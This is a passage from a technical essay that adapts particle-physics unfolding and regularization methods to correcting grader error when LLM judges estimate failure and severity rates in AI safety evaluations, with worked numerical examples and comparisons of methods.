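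Correction factors introduce little error when few events change bins. *Study of Charged-Current ep Interactions at Q2 > 200 GeV2* compared bin-by-bin factors with a matrix method on data from the ZEUS detector in Hamburg, where migration between bins was small, and the results differed by much less than the statistical errors. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the matrix method was a single step based on Bayes' theorem, and Schmitt notes that physicists typically start such methods from the simulated spectrum. The result also doesn't carry over to rare failures, where migration is large. In the example, 73% of the responses in the "flagged" bin belong in the other one.

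### Prediction-powered inference

Newer methods treat the grade as a rough prediction of the human label. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, subtracts the average error measured on a labeled sample from the flagged rate. If the grader flags 6.7% of a labeled random sample and people find failures in 2% of it, the evaluator subtracts the difference, 4.7 points, from the flagged rate of the full evaluation. The method needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

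A refinement called PPI++ adds an adjustable weight w:

θ = (failure share among the labels) + w × (flagged rate in the evaluation − flagged rate among the labeled responses).

A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. PPI++ picks the weight that minimizes the variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a weight of 1/J gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The methods therefore differ only in how much they adjust the estimate when the grader's flagged rate differs between the evaluation and the labeled sample.

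This choice matters a great deal in the 2% example. Suppose people label 500 responses drawn at random from the population under evaluation, which will contain about 10 failures, and the grader labels another 2,000. The standard variance formulas then give these 95% margins, which are approximate because 10 failures are so few:

| Method | Weight w | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | ± 1.2 |
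| PPI++ | 0.21 | ± 1.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | ± 2.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.18 | ± 2.6 |

Two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the grader. Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to learn the grader's error rates and discards what they reveal directly about how common failures are. PPI++ keeps that information, but the grader adds little to it. Even with unlimited grading, PPI++ can reduce the variance of the human-only estimate by at most the squared correlation between grade and truth,

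ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / [f(1 − f)],

which is 0.23 here. That would shorten the interval by 12%. A grader can have a respectable sensitivity and specificity and still have a low correlation with the truth, because most of its flags are false when failures are rare.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for pass/fail grades and large samples, the original prediction-powered method always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance possible. Maximum likelihood, which fits θ, Se and Sp jointly to all the labels and grades, also reaches this minimum. In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

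Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and a tenth of the votes as labels. The graders were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless for a percentage. PPI++ and maximum likelihood gave intervals of 27 to 30 points. They do not report what the labels alone would have given, but the usual formula gives a width of about 23 to 26 points for the 41 to 49 labels in each pair. By that calculation, PPI++ and maximum likelihood avoided the harm of a weak grader but gained nothing from using it.

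Shen and colleagues estimated how often Alpaca-7B, an early open model, gave unsafe responses to prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the grader. They used maximum likelihood and confined the grader's error rates to a plausible range computed from the human labels. This adds a small bias but reduces noise, as smoothing does in physics. The mean squared error was around 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods. When they also grouped the responses by the grader's confidence and estimated each group separately, it was more than 30% lower in the tests with the fewest labels.

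### When the calibration set has a different failure rate

All of these efficiency results assume that the labeled responses are a random sample of the population under evaluation. Chen and colleagues leave violations of this assumption to future work. Lee and colleagues examine one violation by holding the true rate in the evaluation at 50% and varying it in the calibration set from 25% to 75%, with the grader's sensitivity and specificity the same in both. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased, but the original prediction-powered method and estimators based on the probability of the true label given the grade were biased whenever the two rates differed.

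Lee and colleagues did not include PPI++ in that comparison, but the weighted formula shows that it has the same weakness. With any weight other than 1/J, part of the calibration set's failure rate stays in the answer. These are the expected results in the 2% example, ignoring chance:

| Method | Labels from a random sample (2% failures) | Labels from a half-failures set |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, uncorrected | 6.7% | 6.7% |
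| Flagged rate × precision | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| Bin-by-bin factor | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| PPI++, weight computed from the labeled set | 2.0% | 22% |
| Human labels alone | 2.0% | 50% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The choice between the methods therefore depends mainly on where the labels come from. If they are a random sample of the evaluated responses, PPI++ or maximum likelihood is better. If the evaluator has enriched the calibration set with failures or is reusing an old one, Rogan–Gladen is safer, provided the grader's error rates have stayed the same. This is a strong assumption, especially when evaluators use one calibration set for several models.

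### When correcting makes things worse

Correcting a pass/fail rate removes bias but adds noise, sometimes so much that the corrected rate has a higher mean squared error (which combines bias and noise) than the raw rate. Fiedler reports that Greiner showed this for the Rogan–Gladen estimator in 2003, by approximation and by simulation.

Correction can increase the typical error when the grader is good but the calibration set is small. If the specificity in the example is raised to 0.99, the flagged rate is 2.8%, which is 0.8 points too high, and its typical total error is about 0.9 points. If the evaluator has labeled only 100 acceptable responses, the corrected rate has a typical error of 1.2 points. The flagged rate is therefore closer to the truth on average, although its usual 95% interval would miss the true rate more than half the time. The evaluator could report the flagged rate with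 the wider corrected interval beside it.

Correction can also increase the error when the true rate is near the point where the grader's two kinds of error cancel, which is 33% for the original grader. At a true rate of 30%, the raw score is off by only half a point, and correcting it with 100 labeled failures and 400 labeled acceptable responses raises the typical error from 1.1 points to 1.8.

Lee and colleagues also ask when the corrected rate is more precise than a rate estimated directly from the same human labels. They measured the sensitivity and specificity of seven graders on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for comparing answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. These results fit Choi and colleagues' finding that calibration rarely reduced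 the number of labels needed on multiple-choice questions.

The condition is much harder to meet when failures are rare. Under the formula that Lee and colleagues derive for graders with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 0.85 when half the responses are failures, even with unlimited grading. At a failure rate of 2%, both must exceed 0.98. However, the comparison counts all the labeling effort against a single evaluation, so a calibration set that remains valid for many evaluations could still be worth collecting.

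A grader too inaccurate to meet this condition can still help choose which responses people read. Chen and colleagues outline an extension that allows this, using the same kind of weighting as the previous section's example of flagged and passed responses. In the 2% example, the grader flags about 134 of 2,000 responses. If people label all of those and a random 366 of the rest, for 500 labels in total, the margin is roughly ± 0.7 points, compared with ± 1.2 for 500 labels chosen at random. The ± 0.7 is approximate because the 366 passed responses would contain, on average, less than one missed failure.

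## Correcting a distribution of severity grades

A pass/fail grade does not distinguish a vague hint from complete instructions for causing harm. Evaluators often use a scale with several levels instead, and then they want to know the true share of responses at each level. The folding equation q = Kp still applies. If there are as many grades as true levels, the evaluator can solve it by inverting the response matrix:

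p = K⁻¹q.

With two levels, this calculation is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The calculation can become very noisy with more levels, and physicists have developed several ways to reduce the noise.

Most of this section uses an invented grader with three levels. Each column of its response matrix shows how it grades responses of one true level:

| Grade given | True refusal | True partial compliance | True severe failure |
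|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Partial | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Severe | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Suppose the tested model refuses 90% of the time, partially complies 2% of the time and fails severely 8% of the time. The expected grades are 64.3% refusal, 20.6% partial and 15.1% severe, so the raw grades nearly double the severe share and make partial compliance look ten times as common as it is. Inverting K gives the severe share as

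p₃ = (5/3)·q₃ − (5/6)·q₂,

which is 25.2% − 17.2% = 8%, the true value. With 500 responses and a perfectly known K, the standard error of this estimate is 3.3 points. A perfect grader would bring it down to 1.2 points. The partial share comes out at 2% with a standard error of 6.0 points, so it would be negative in more than a third of such tests.

### Why inversion magnifies noise

The extra noise comes from differences that the grader blurs. Moving two responses out of the middle level, one to each end, changes the counts by (1, −2, 1). Multiplying this change by K gives (0.3, −0.6, 0.3), the same pattern at 30% of its size. A change that exchanges severe failures for refusals, (1, 0, −1), keeps 60% of its size. Inversion recovers the true counts by dividing the first pattern by 0.3 and the second by 0.6. Chance variation in the grades contains some of both patterns, so inversion also magnifies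 the part that follows the first pattern about 3.3 times and the part that follows the second about 1.7 times.

The same blurring makes different true distributions hard to tell apart. If the true shares were 86%, 10% and 4%, the expected shares of the grades would be 63.1%, 23.0% and 13.9%. Halving the true severe share and multiplying the true partial share by five changes no grade's expected share by more than 2.4 percentage points. In a test of 500 responses, chance alone moves the share of partial grades by about 1.8 points.

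In particle physics the magnification can be enormous. In Kuusela's example of a blurred histogram, the true counts are at most a few hundred per bin, but inverting the response matrix produces estimates on the order of 10¹³ because the detector has almost erased the finest patterns.

The condition number of K measures this danger. Gras gives the rule of thumb that a response matrix with a condition number below about 10 needs no regularization. The matrix in the example has a condition number of 3.4, so by this rule an evaluator with this grader should invert K without regularization and accept the standard error of 3.3 points.

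Longer scales are more likely to cross the threshold. Suppose a grader is right half the time and otherwise misses by one level, too high or too low with equal probability. At the two ends of the scale, where it can miss in only one direction, it is right three quarters of the time. Its condition number is 4 on a three-level scale, 10 on a five-level scale, 41 on a ten-level scale and about 4,000 on a 100-point scale. A grader that never missed by more than one point out of 100 would be far better than any real one, but it still could not recover the share of responses that deserve exactly 63 points, because it can hardly distinguish them from those that deserve 62 or 64.

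Real graders can also avoid the top of a scale, which would hide the worst failures in a safety evaluation. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) measured full response matrices for language models that scored drawings from 0 to 5 in a clinical task, not a safety evaluation. All three models tended to move extreme scores toward the center. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings that deserved one. When a grader gives most true 5s a 4, the columns of K for these two levels become similar, and inversion has to rely on small differences between them. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with this central tendency, and plain inversion brought its grades much closer to the true distribution. Improving the grader may help more than any correction. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 recognized 52 of the true 5s instead of 22.

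### Merging levels

Physicists often avoid the problem by using wider bins, and evaluators can merge severity levels. In the example, merging refusals with partial compliance leaves a pass/fail grade in which only severe responses fail. This lowers the standard error of the severe share from 3.3 points to 2.7.

Merging refusals and partial responses into one level adds an assumption, that the calibration set contains them in the same proportions as the tested model's responses. The grader wrongly marks 10% of refusals as severe but 25% of partial responses, so its false-flag rate for the merged level depends on the mix. For the tested model the rate is 10.3%. If the evaluator measures it on a calibration set with 20 partial responses for every 70 refusals, the rate is 13.3%, and the corrected severe share is 3.1% instead of 8%. Kuusela calls this wide-bin bias. Each entry of K is an average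 over everything in a true bin, and the wider the bin, the more that average depends on the simulation or calibration set used to estimate it.

Merging is more attractive when graders do not really use all the levels. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted a measurement model to language models' ratings on several scales, including ones for insults and violence. On the insult scale, one of the steps between levels was out of order, and merging one or two adjacent levels would probably fix it. Agreement between graders does not reveal this problem, since the language models agreed well on the violence scale even though its steps were out of order.

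Another simplification is to describe the grader's errors with fewer numbers. A full response matrix has 6 free entries for three severity levels and 30 for six. *CORDIAL* (2026), a method for calibrating ordinal grades from few labels, treats the language model as a noisy sensor with errors of offset, gain and concentration. This makes K easier to estimate, but inverting the resulting matrix can still magnify noise.

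### Penalizing jagged answers

If an evaluator wants to keep a long scale, the grades alone may not determine the answer, and regularization has to fill the gap. Its most common form, Tikhonov regularization, looks for the histogram λ that minimizes

(y − Kλ)ᵀC⁻¹(y − Kλ) + τ·|Lλ|².

The first term measures how badly the folded answer fits the recorded counts y, giving less weight to noisier bins through the matrix C of their variances. The second is the penalty. The matrix L usually computes the curvature at each bin, which is the difference between twice that bin's count and the sum of its neighbors' counts. A straight line has no curvature, while a jagged histogram has a lot. Kuusela gives the solution in closed form, if negative counts are allowed:

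λ = (KᵀC⁻¹K + τLᵀL)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹y.

When τ = 0, this gives the ordinary least-squares answer, which is the same as inverting K when K is square. A larger τ makes the answer smoother and less noisy but more biased. Kuusela also shows that the penalty is mathematically the same as a Bayesian prior, an advance assumption about which answers are likely.

Croft (2026), in *Blobel's Regularized Unfolding*, explains the effect pattern by pattern. A change of coordinates splits the answer into independent patterns, from broad slopes to fine ripples, and the penalty multiplies each pattern by a filter factor

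h = 1/(1 + τd),

where d is large for patterns that are jagged and poorly measured. Inversion keeps every pattern at full size. Tikhonov regularization keeps the smooth ones nearly intact and suppresses the ripples, on the assumption that they contain mostly noise.

For shares of graded items, Bunse and colleagues use a simpler loss. On a three-level scale it is

|q − Kp|² + (τ/2)·(p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃)²,

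with shares that cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Because they sum to 1, the expression p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃ equals 1 − 3p₂. The penalty therefore disappears only when exactly one third of the responses are partial. On a three-level severity scale, a preference for smoothness is a belief that a third of the responses partially comply.

In the example, where the model gives few partial responses, this belief distorts the estimate even if the evaluator has so many responses that the grades contain no noise. The estimated severe share falls from 8% to 4.1% at τ = 0.01 and to 0.2% at τ = 0.03, while the estimated partial share rises from 2% to 9.8% and then to 17.7%. The filter factor for the pattern (1, −2, 1) is 1/(1 + 33.3τ), so τ = 0.01 removes a quarter of the pattern and τ = 0.03 removes half. Here the pattern is a real gap between a large group of refusals and a small group of severe failures.

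With 500 responses, setting τ to 0.01 lowers the standard error of the severe share from 3.3 points to 2.9 but adds a bias of 3.9 points, so the typical total error rises to 4.9 points. Smoothing at this strength would reduce the total error only in tests with fewer than about 80 responses. Smoothing works much better when the true distribution is smooth. If the true shares were 50%, 33% and 17%, setting τ to 0.03 would lower the standard error from 4.2 points to 3.2 with almost no bias.

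A curvature penalty also suppresses only jagged patterns, but some safety graders give similar grades to responses at opposite ends of the scale. One grader in *HarmMetric Eval* gave irrelevant responses an average of 4.4 out of 5 and repetitions of the prompt 4.7. It gave an average of 4.0 to some harmful responses that began with a refusal and then complied. For such a grader, replacing harmless responses with harmful ones barely changes the distribution of grades that K predicts. In the three-level example, that replacement is the pattern (1, 0, −1), which has zero curvature, so the penalty would not reduce the noise in it.

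### Pulling toward a reference

The number of particles in a physical spectrum may fall by several orders of magnitude from one end of the histogram to the other. A penalty on curvature would distort this expected slope, so two widely used methods measure smoothness relative to a simulated spectrum, λ^ref.

SVD unfolding, which Höcker and Kartvelishvili published in 1996, is named after singular value decomposition, which splits K into patterns and the factor by which K shrinks each one. The method penalizes the curvature of the ratio λ/λ^ref. If the true spectrum is the simulated spectrum times a constant, this ratio is flat and the penalty is zero. Schmitt's program TUnfold can instead penalize the curvature of the difference λ − λ^ref. Gras notes that TUnfold can first rescale the reference to match the size of the data.

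An evaluator's natural reference would be the previous version of the model. Suppose that model refused 89% of the time, partially complied 10% of the time and failed severely 1% of the time. The new model fails severely 8% of the time, and the grades again contain no noise. With τ = 0.03, the TUnfold penalty gives a severe share of 6.0%, much closer to the true 8% than the 0.2% from the plain curvature penalty. The TUnfold penalty pulls the partial share halfway from 2% to the old model's 10%, and part of that increase is taken from the severe share.

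The SVD penalty gives an estimate of 1.2% for severe failures. It divides each share by the old model's share, which is only 1% for severe failures, so any growth in them increases the penalty sharply. An evaluator would conclude that severe failures had barely increased when they had become eight times as common. The same τ is a much stronger setting for this method, but other methods can also produce this kind of error.

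Brenner and colleagues observed the same tendency in physics, using the two-peaked spectrum that they gradually distorted away from the simulated one. The bias of SVD unfolding and of the iterative method described below grew strongly with the distortion. TUnfold, which they ran with a preference for smoothness alone, had almost the same bias at every level of distortion. At low distortion, where the reference was nearly right, the methods that used it had the smallest bias. But evaluators don't know before the measurement whether the reference is nearly right, and they test a new model because it may differ from the old one.

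### Stopping an iteration early

D'Agostini's method, which repeatedly adjusts a guess at the true shares, has no explicit penalty. Each step is the update

new p_j = p_j · Σᵢ K_ij · qᵢ/(Kp)ᵢ.

For each grade, the algorithm divides the observed share by the share that the current guess predicts. It then multiplies the estimated share of each true level by an average of these ratios, weighted by how often responses of that level receive each grade. In the example, starting from equal shares gives predicted grades of 35% refusal, 30% partial and 35% severe. Refusal grades are 1.84 times as common as predicted, partial grades 0.69 times and severe grades 0.43 times. The multiplier for true refusals is 0.7 × 1.84 + 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.43 = 1.47, which raises their estimated share from 33% to 49%.

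If the algorithm runs long enough, it reaches the maximum-likelihood answer, which is as noisy as inversion except that no share can be negative. In Kuusela's demonstration, the estimate was close to the truth after 100 steps but had spikes far higher than anything in the true histogram after 100,000. Broad features appear in early steps and ripples in later ones, so physicists regularize by stopping before the ripples grow. However, Kuusela (2024) notes that stopping early biases the answer toward the initial guess.

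In the example the bias is severe. RooUnfold, a standard physics package, runs four steps by default. Four steps from equal shares give a partial share of 19.7%, almost ten times the truth. The severe share is 8.6%, which looks accurate but is only passing through on its way down from 33%. After ten steps it is 5.3%, and it later climbs slowly back to 8%. Four steps from the previous model's shares raise the severe share from 1.0% to only 1.7%. The table compares all these methods on the same noise-free grades:

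| Method | Refusal | Partial | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Raw grades | 64.3% | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| Plain inversion | 90.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Curvature penalty, τ = 0.01 | 86.1% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| Curvature penalty, τ = 0.03 | 82.2% | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| TUnfold penalty, previous model as reference, τ = 0.03 | 88.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| SVD penalty, previous model as reference, τ = 0.03 | 87.9% | 10.9% | 1.2% |
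| D'Agostini, four steps from equal shares | 71.7% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| D'Agostini, four steps from the previous model | 88.2% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

Each update multiplies the current share of each severity level by a factor, so a share that starts at zero stays at zero. For example, if the previous model had no severe failures in its test and the evaluator used its shares as the starting guess, the new model's estimated severe share would remain zero regardless of the grades or the number of steps. Kuusela's version of the algorithm requires every starting value to be positive, and Gras recommends a flat starting guess.

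### Smoothing hidden in neural networks

Newer methods unfold individual events instead of histograms. The best known is OmniFold, which needs simulated events that have both a true and a recorded value. First, a neural network learns to tell real recorded events from simulated ones. The algorithm uses the network's output to weight each simulated event so that the weighted simulation looks like the data. A second network then learns these weights as a function of the true values, which gives a new estimate of the truth. The two steps then repeat. Kuusela shows that this is D'Agostini's iteration without bins. OmniFold needs no response matrix and can handle many variables at once.

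The number of iterations regularizes OmniFold, as it does D'Agostini's method. According to *A Practical Guide to Unbinned Unfolding* (2025), the software runs three iterations by default, but physicists testing it against a known answer have sometimes run as many as 70 or 100. *Machine Learning-Assisted Unfolding for Neutrino Cross-section Measurements with the OmniFold Technique* (2025) used 45, because more iterations reduce the dependence on the initial simulation.

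The networks also add smoothing, which is harder to see. Kuusela compared 200 iterations of OmniFold using networks trained for 10 passes through the data with 200 iterations using networks trained for 100, to show that training also controls the regularization. The setup had trouble with features about as narrow as the detector's blur. Theory partly explains the effect of training. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) examines linear regression, where stopping training early is predicted to act like a quadratic penalty that weakens as training goes on. A short training run therefore resembles Tikhonov regularization in which nobody has specified the strength τ.

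Croft objects that a physicist cannot separate what OmniFold learned from the data from what the network's design contributed. With an explicit penalty, the physicist can read this separation from the filter factors for every pattern. More flexible networks do not remove the dependence on the simulation either. *Analysis-ready Generative Unfolding* (2025) reduced each event to six summary numbers and found that some dependence remained, both in OmniFold and in a method that generates true events directly. The summaries had left out information that affected how the detector blurred the events. A grade is an even shorter summary of a response, so a network trained to correct grades could have a similar problem. A calibration set of a few hundred labels would probably also be too small to train one.

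### When smoothing helps

Bunse and colleagues measured how much smoothing can improve estimates in experiments on book reviews and telescope recordings. They drew 5,000 test samples of 1,000 items from each dataset and knew the true shares in every sample. They measured error as how far along the scale an estimate's shares would have to move to match the true shares, on a range from 0 (perfect) to 1.

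They compared plain correction with the same correction plus the curvature penalty. In one set of tests, every possible combination of true shares was equally likely. In another they kept only the smoothest samples, choosing the cutoff so that the samples were about as smooth as real data. These are the average errors:

| Data and true shares | Plain correction | With curvature penalty | Change |
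|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope, arbitrary | 0.0259 | 0.0226 | −13% |
| Telescope, smooth | 0.0268 | 0.0169 | −37% |
| Telescope, realistic spectra | 0.0211 | 0.0140 | −34% |
| Reviews, arbitrary | 0.0306 | 0.0306 | none |
| Reviews, smooth | 0.0255 | 0.0255 | none |
| Reviews, actual books | 0.0166 | 0.0166 | none |

The penalty reduced the error even for arbitrary shares. Bunse and colleagues attribute this to neighboring classes being hard to tell apart, which leads a plain correction to overestimate one class and underestimate its neighbor. They also added smoothing to other quantification methods, and the smoothed versions were almost always at least as accurate as the originals. On the reviews, their most accurate method improved by 11% for arbitrary shares and 5% for smooth ones.

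These gains depended on good tuning. The researchers chose τ with 1,000 further samples whose true shares they also knew, and the search could select almost no smoothing where smoothing did not help. An evaluator with one test and a few hundred labels has much less data for choosing τ. The simple correction also gained nothing on the reviews, whose five-level scale is closer to a typical severity scale than the 12 energy classes are. A likely reason is that a good classifier on a short scale leaves little noise for the penalty to remove, which would agree with the rule about condition numbers.

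Comparisons within physics do not consistently favor one method. In *Analysis of distorted measurements*, Zech (2016) tuned each method to minimize its error on several simulated spectra. Early-stopped iteration did best, and SVD unfolding failed in some examples. Croft tested one of Blobel's methods, which combines a curvature penalty with smooth curves instead of bins. Its mean squared error on a two-peaked spectrum was 0.0025, compared with 0.0032 for four steps of iteration, 0.0046 for Tikhonov regularization, and 0.0205 for plain inversion.

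Croft's second spectrum fell steeply, as the shares of responses at each severity grade do for a mostly well-behaved model. On this spectrum, Blobel's method had an error of 0.076, more than twice the 0.033 of plain inversion, although the paper concludes that it had the lowest error of the four methods. Tikhonov regularization and the iteration had errors of 0.016 and 0.014. Despite their small total error, the Tikhonov estimates were biased by an average of 0.63 standard errors, twice as much as on the two-peaked spectrum.

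The assumption of smoothness is especially doubtful for safety grades. Bunse and colleagues measure jaggedness on a scale from 0 to 1. Reviews of individual books average 0.037, and five-class distributions drawn at random average 0.0995. A perfectly behaved model, with every response in the lowest of five grades, scores 0.167, so by this measure the result a developer hopes for is less plausible than an average random distribution. The three-level example scores 0.22.

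Bunse and colleagues leave the choice of penalty to whoever knows the application, so an evaluator could replace smoothness with a preference for shares that fall steadily from harmless to severe. This would suit a well-behaved model, but it would also treat a small group of severe failures as noise if there were few partial responses below it. A model might produce this pattern if it refuses almost everything but complies fully with one kind of jailbreak.

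Whether a distribution counts as smooth also depends on how the evaluator divides the scale. Zech points out that unfolding a distribution of masses generally gives a different answer from unfolding the squares of the same masses. The choice of severity levels is even more arbitrary. Splitting "refusal" into "refuses outright" and "refuses but discusses the topic" changes the curvature of the distribution, and therefore the estimated share of severe failures, even if the model stays the same.

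*Unfolding & regularization*, a software guide from the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, therefore requires physicists who smooth their results to study the resulting bias and check whether the error bars still contain the true value as often as they should. Zech also recommends publishing an unsmoothed result in wide bins next to the smoothed one, because readers cannot safely use smoothed histograms for quantitative tests. An evaluator could similarly report the merged pass/fail rate for severe failures beside any smoothed distribution.

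## Choosing how strongly to smooth

Every smoothing method has a setting that someone must choose, and the choice can determine the result. In the previous section's three-level example, raising τ from 0 to 0.03 lowered the estimated share of severe failures from 8%, the true value, to 0.2%. An evaluator who tried several settings and kept the result they liked best could report almost any share between those two.

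Too little smoothing leaves noise and too much introduces bias, so analysts usually aim to minimize the mean squared error. An evaluator can calculate the variance from the grades and K, but the bias depends on the unknown true distribution. Plain inversion is unbiased and could serve as a check on the bias, but it is too noisy to reveal much when smoothing is needed. Statisticians have therefore proposed rules that replace the mean squared error with something the analyst can calculate or simulate. Kuusela lists eight and notes that physicists have limited experience of how they compare in unfolding.

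### Rules that use only the recorded data

Cross-validation picks the smoothing strength that predicts held-out data with the smallest total error. For each strength, the analyst leaves out part of the data, unfolds the rest, folds the result back through K and compares it with the part left out, then repeats this for other parts. On a three-level scale, an evaluator could leave out a tenth of the responses at a time. Leaving out one bin at a time, as one version does, would be useless there because any two shares determine the third.

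Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), which recent versions of TUnfold offer, estimates the prediction error without holding anything back:

SURE = χ² + 2ν − n.

Here χ² measures the misfit between the refolded result and the n recorded bins. In Tikhonov regularization, the effective number of free parameters, ν, is the sum of the filter factors, so a pattern kept at half size counts as half a parameter. Weaker smoothing lowers χ² but raises ν.

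An information criterion makes a similar trade. Volobouev (2018), in *On the Expectation-Maximization Unfolding with Smoothing*, minimizes

AICc = −2 ln L + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1),

where L is the likelihood of the recorded counts, k the effective number of parameters and N the number of events. On a simulated spectrum with two peaks, the rule on average chose about as much smoothing as minimized the error. On a steeply falling spectrum it smoothed far too much, because 58% of the recorded bins were empty and the method overestimated k. Multiplying k by the share of bins that contained any events improved the choice considerably. A 100-point severity scale with many unused grades could cause the same problem.

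Cross-validation, SURE and the information criterion all measure errors in the recorded data, after the detector or grader has blurred them. In the three-level example, K shrinks the pattern (1, −2, 1) to 30% of its size, so a squared error in that pattern counts for only 9% of its true size.

The L-curve shows the trade-off between fit and smoothness. To draw it, as Schmitt (2012) describes in *TUnfold*, the analyst repeats the unfolding at many values of τ and plots the logarithm of the penalty, without the factor τ, against the logarithm of the misfit. As τ grows, the penalty often falls steeply at first with little loss of fit, then levels off as the fit worsens. The analyst chooses the τ at the corner between these two stretches, where the curvature is greatest.

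*Regularized Unfolding of gamma-ray Spectra for Nuclear Physics Applications* (2025) reports that the corner reliably marked the best smoothing strength for simple spectra but failed to in another case, where smoothing brought no clear benefit. A three-level severity scale has no such corner, because the curvature penalty acts on only one pattern and, with the simple loss from the previous section, different grades shift the curve without changing its shape.

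TUnfold can also minimize the average global correlation coefficient. For each unfolded bin, this coefficient measures how well the other bins predict its value:

ρᵢ = √(1 − 1/[(V⁻¹)ᵢᵢ · Vᵢᵢ]),

where V is the covariance matrix of the result. Without smoothing, neighboring bins have strong negative correlations, because an overestimate in one goes with an underestimate in the next. Heavy smoothing makes neighbors rise and fall together. The average coefficient is smallest somewhere in between. *Measurement of the atmospheric νμ flux with six detection units of KM3NeT/ORCA* (2025), from an undersea neutrino detector, used this rule for a spectrum with three energy bins and arrived at τ = 0.00462. An evaluator would have to drop one severity level before applying the formula, because shares that sum to 1 have a covariance matrix with no inverse.

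Marginal likelihood treats the penalty as a Bayesian prior and picks the strength under which the recorded data are most probable. Kuusela and Panaretos (2015), in *Statistical Unfolding of Elementary Particle Spectra*, maximize

p(y | τ) = ∫ p(y | λ) p(λ | τ) dλ,

which averages the probability of the counts y over all the spectra λ that the prior allows. A weak prior spreads its weight over jagged spectra that would rarely produce these counts, while a strong one gives little weight to spectra that fit. The maximum lies between these extremes. To find it, Kuusela and Panaretos draw plausible spectra at the current strength, reset the strength to match their average roughness, and repeat. In their simulations 30 rounds were enough, and the whole calculation took about eight minutes on a desktop computer. The rule finds the best setting of the chosen prior, which may still be poor if the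 truth isn't smooth.

Goodness of fit sets an upper limit on smoothing. The analyst folds the smoothed result through K and accepts the smoothing strength only if the predicted data differ from the recorded data by no more than chance would explain. Suppose the grades of 500 responses in the three-level example match their expected shares exactly. At τ = 0.025 the χ² is 5.8, just below the usual 5% limit of 6.0, so the fit is acceptable even though the estimated severe share is 0.9% instead of 8%.

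Blobel's automatic rule, which Croft describes, is stricter. The patterns that the penalty suppresses should add about as much to χ² as pure noise would, which is one unit per pattern. In the example, setting τ to 0.03 halves the pattern (1, −2, 1) and adds about 7 units, so it would break the rule. With 100 responses, the same smoothing would add only about 1.4 units, which is close to what noise would add, so it would satisfy the rule, and the severe failures would nearly vanish from the estimate.

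Schmitt tested two of these rules in 2016 on the artificial momentum spectrum that he also used to test bin-by-bin correction. The true spectrum had a width parameter of 1.80, and the simulation used to build K had 2.00. For both misfits in the table, a good result would be around 16:

| Choice of τ | Misfit to recorded data | Misfit to truth | Estimated width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 12.0 | 13.0 | 1.80 ± 0.06 |
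| L-curve, τ = 0.0068 | 13.4 | 28.0 | 1.86 ± 0.06 |
| Global correlation, τ = 0.012 | 15.0 | 100.8 | 1.97 ± 0.05 |

All three results fit the recorded data, but the correlation rule gave a width close to the simulation's and far from the true one. The same rule worked well for D'Agostini's iteration, where it gave 20 steps and a misfit to the truth of 17.9. For another iterative method, it gave 3 steps and a misfit of 158. A rule's success with one unfolding method is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another.

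### Software defaults and stability checks

Kuusela and Panaretos wrote in 2015 that most analyses at the Large Hadron Collider chose the smoothing strength with nonstandard heuristics or, at worst, fixed it by hand. Kuusela warns that analysts "must not rely on the software defaults" and gives RooUnfold's default of four D'Agostini steps as an example. The right number of steps depends on K, the starting guess and the amount of data, none of which the software's programmers can know in advance.

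Croft ran two simulated spectra through four steps, because that number is typical at the collider. The resulting intervals should have contained the truth 68% of the time, but they contained it 62% of the time on the two-peaked spectrum and 41% on the steeply falling one.

A common check is to compare the result with those from nearby settings. *Analysis note* (2025), a measurement with archived data from the ALEPH detector, uses four steps and finds only small changes after the second. *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) uses five steps on data from the same collider, LEP, and repeats the unfolding with four and six. The results shifted by less than 1% in most of the spectrum, which the paper takes as confirmation of a "stable plateau."

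Stability of this kind can also mean that the estimate is changing slowly and is still far from the truth. Suppose the grades in the three-level example are noise-free, and D'Agostini's method starts from the previous model's shares, with 1% severe. Four, five and six steps give severe shares of 1.7%, 1.9% and 2.1%. Comparing the five-step estimate with the other two suggests an uncertainty of 0.2 points, but it is 6 points too low. The two LEP measurements may well be accurate, but comparing neighboring step counts cannot establish that.

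### Tuning on a known truth

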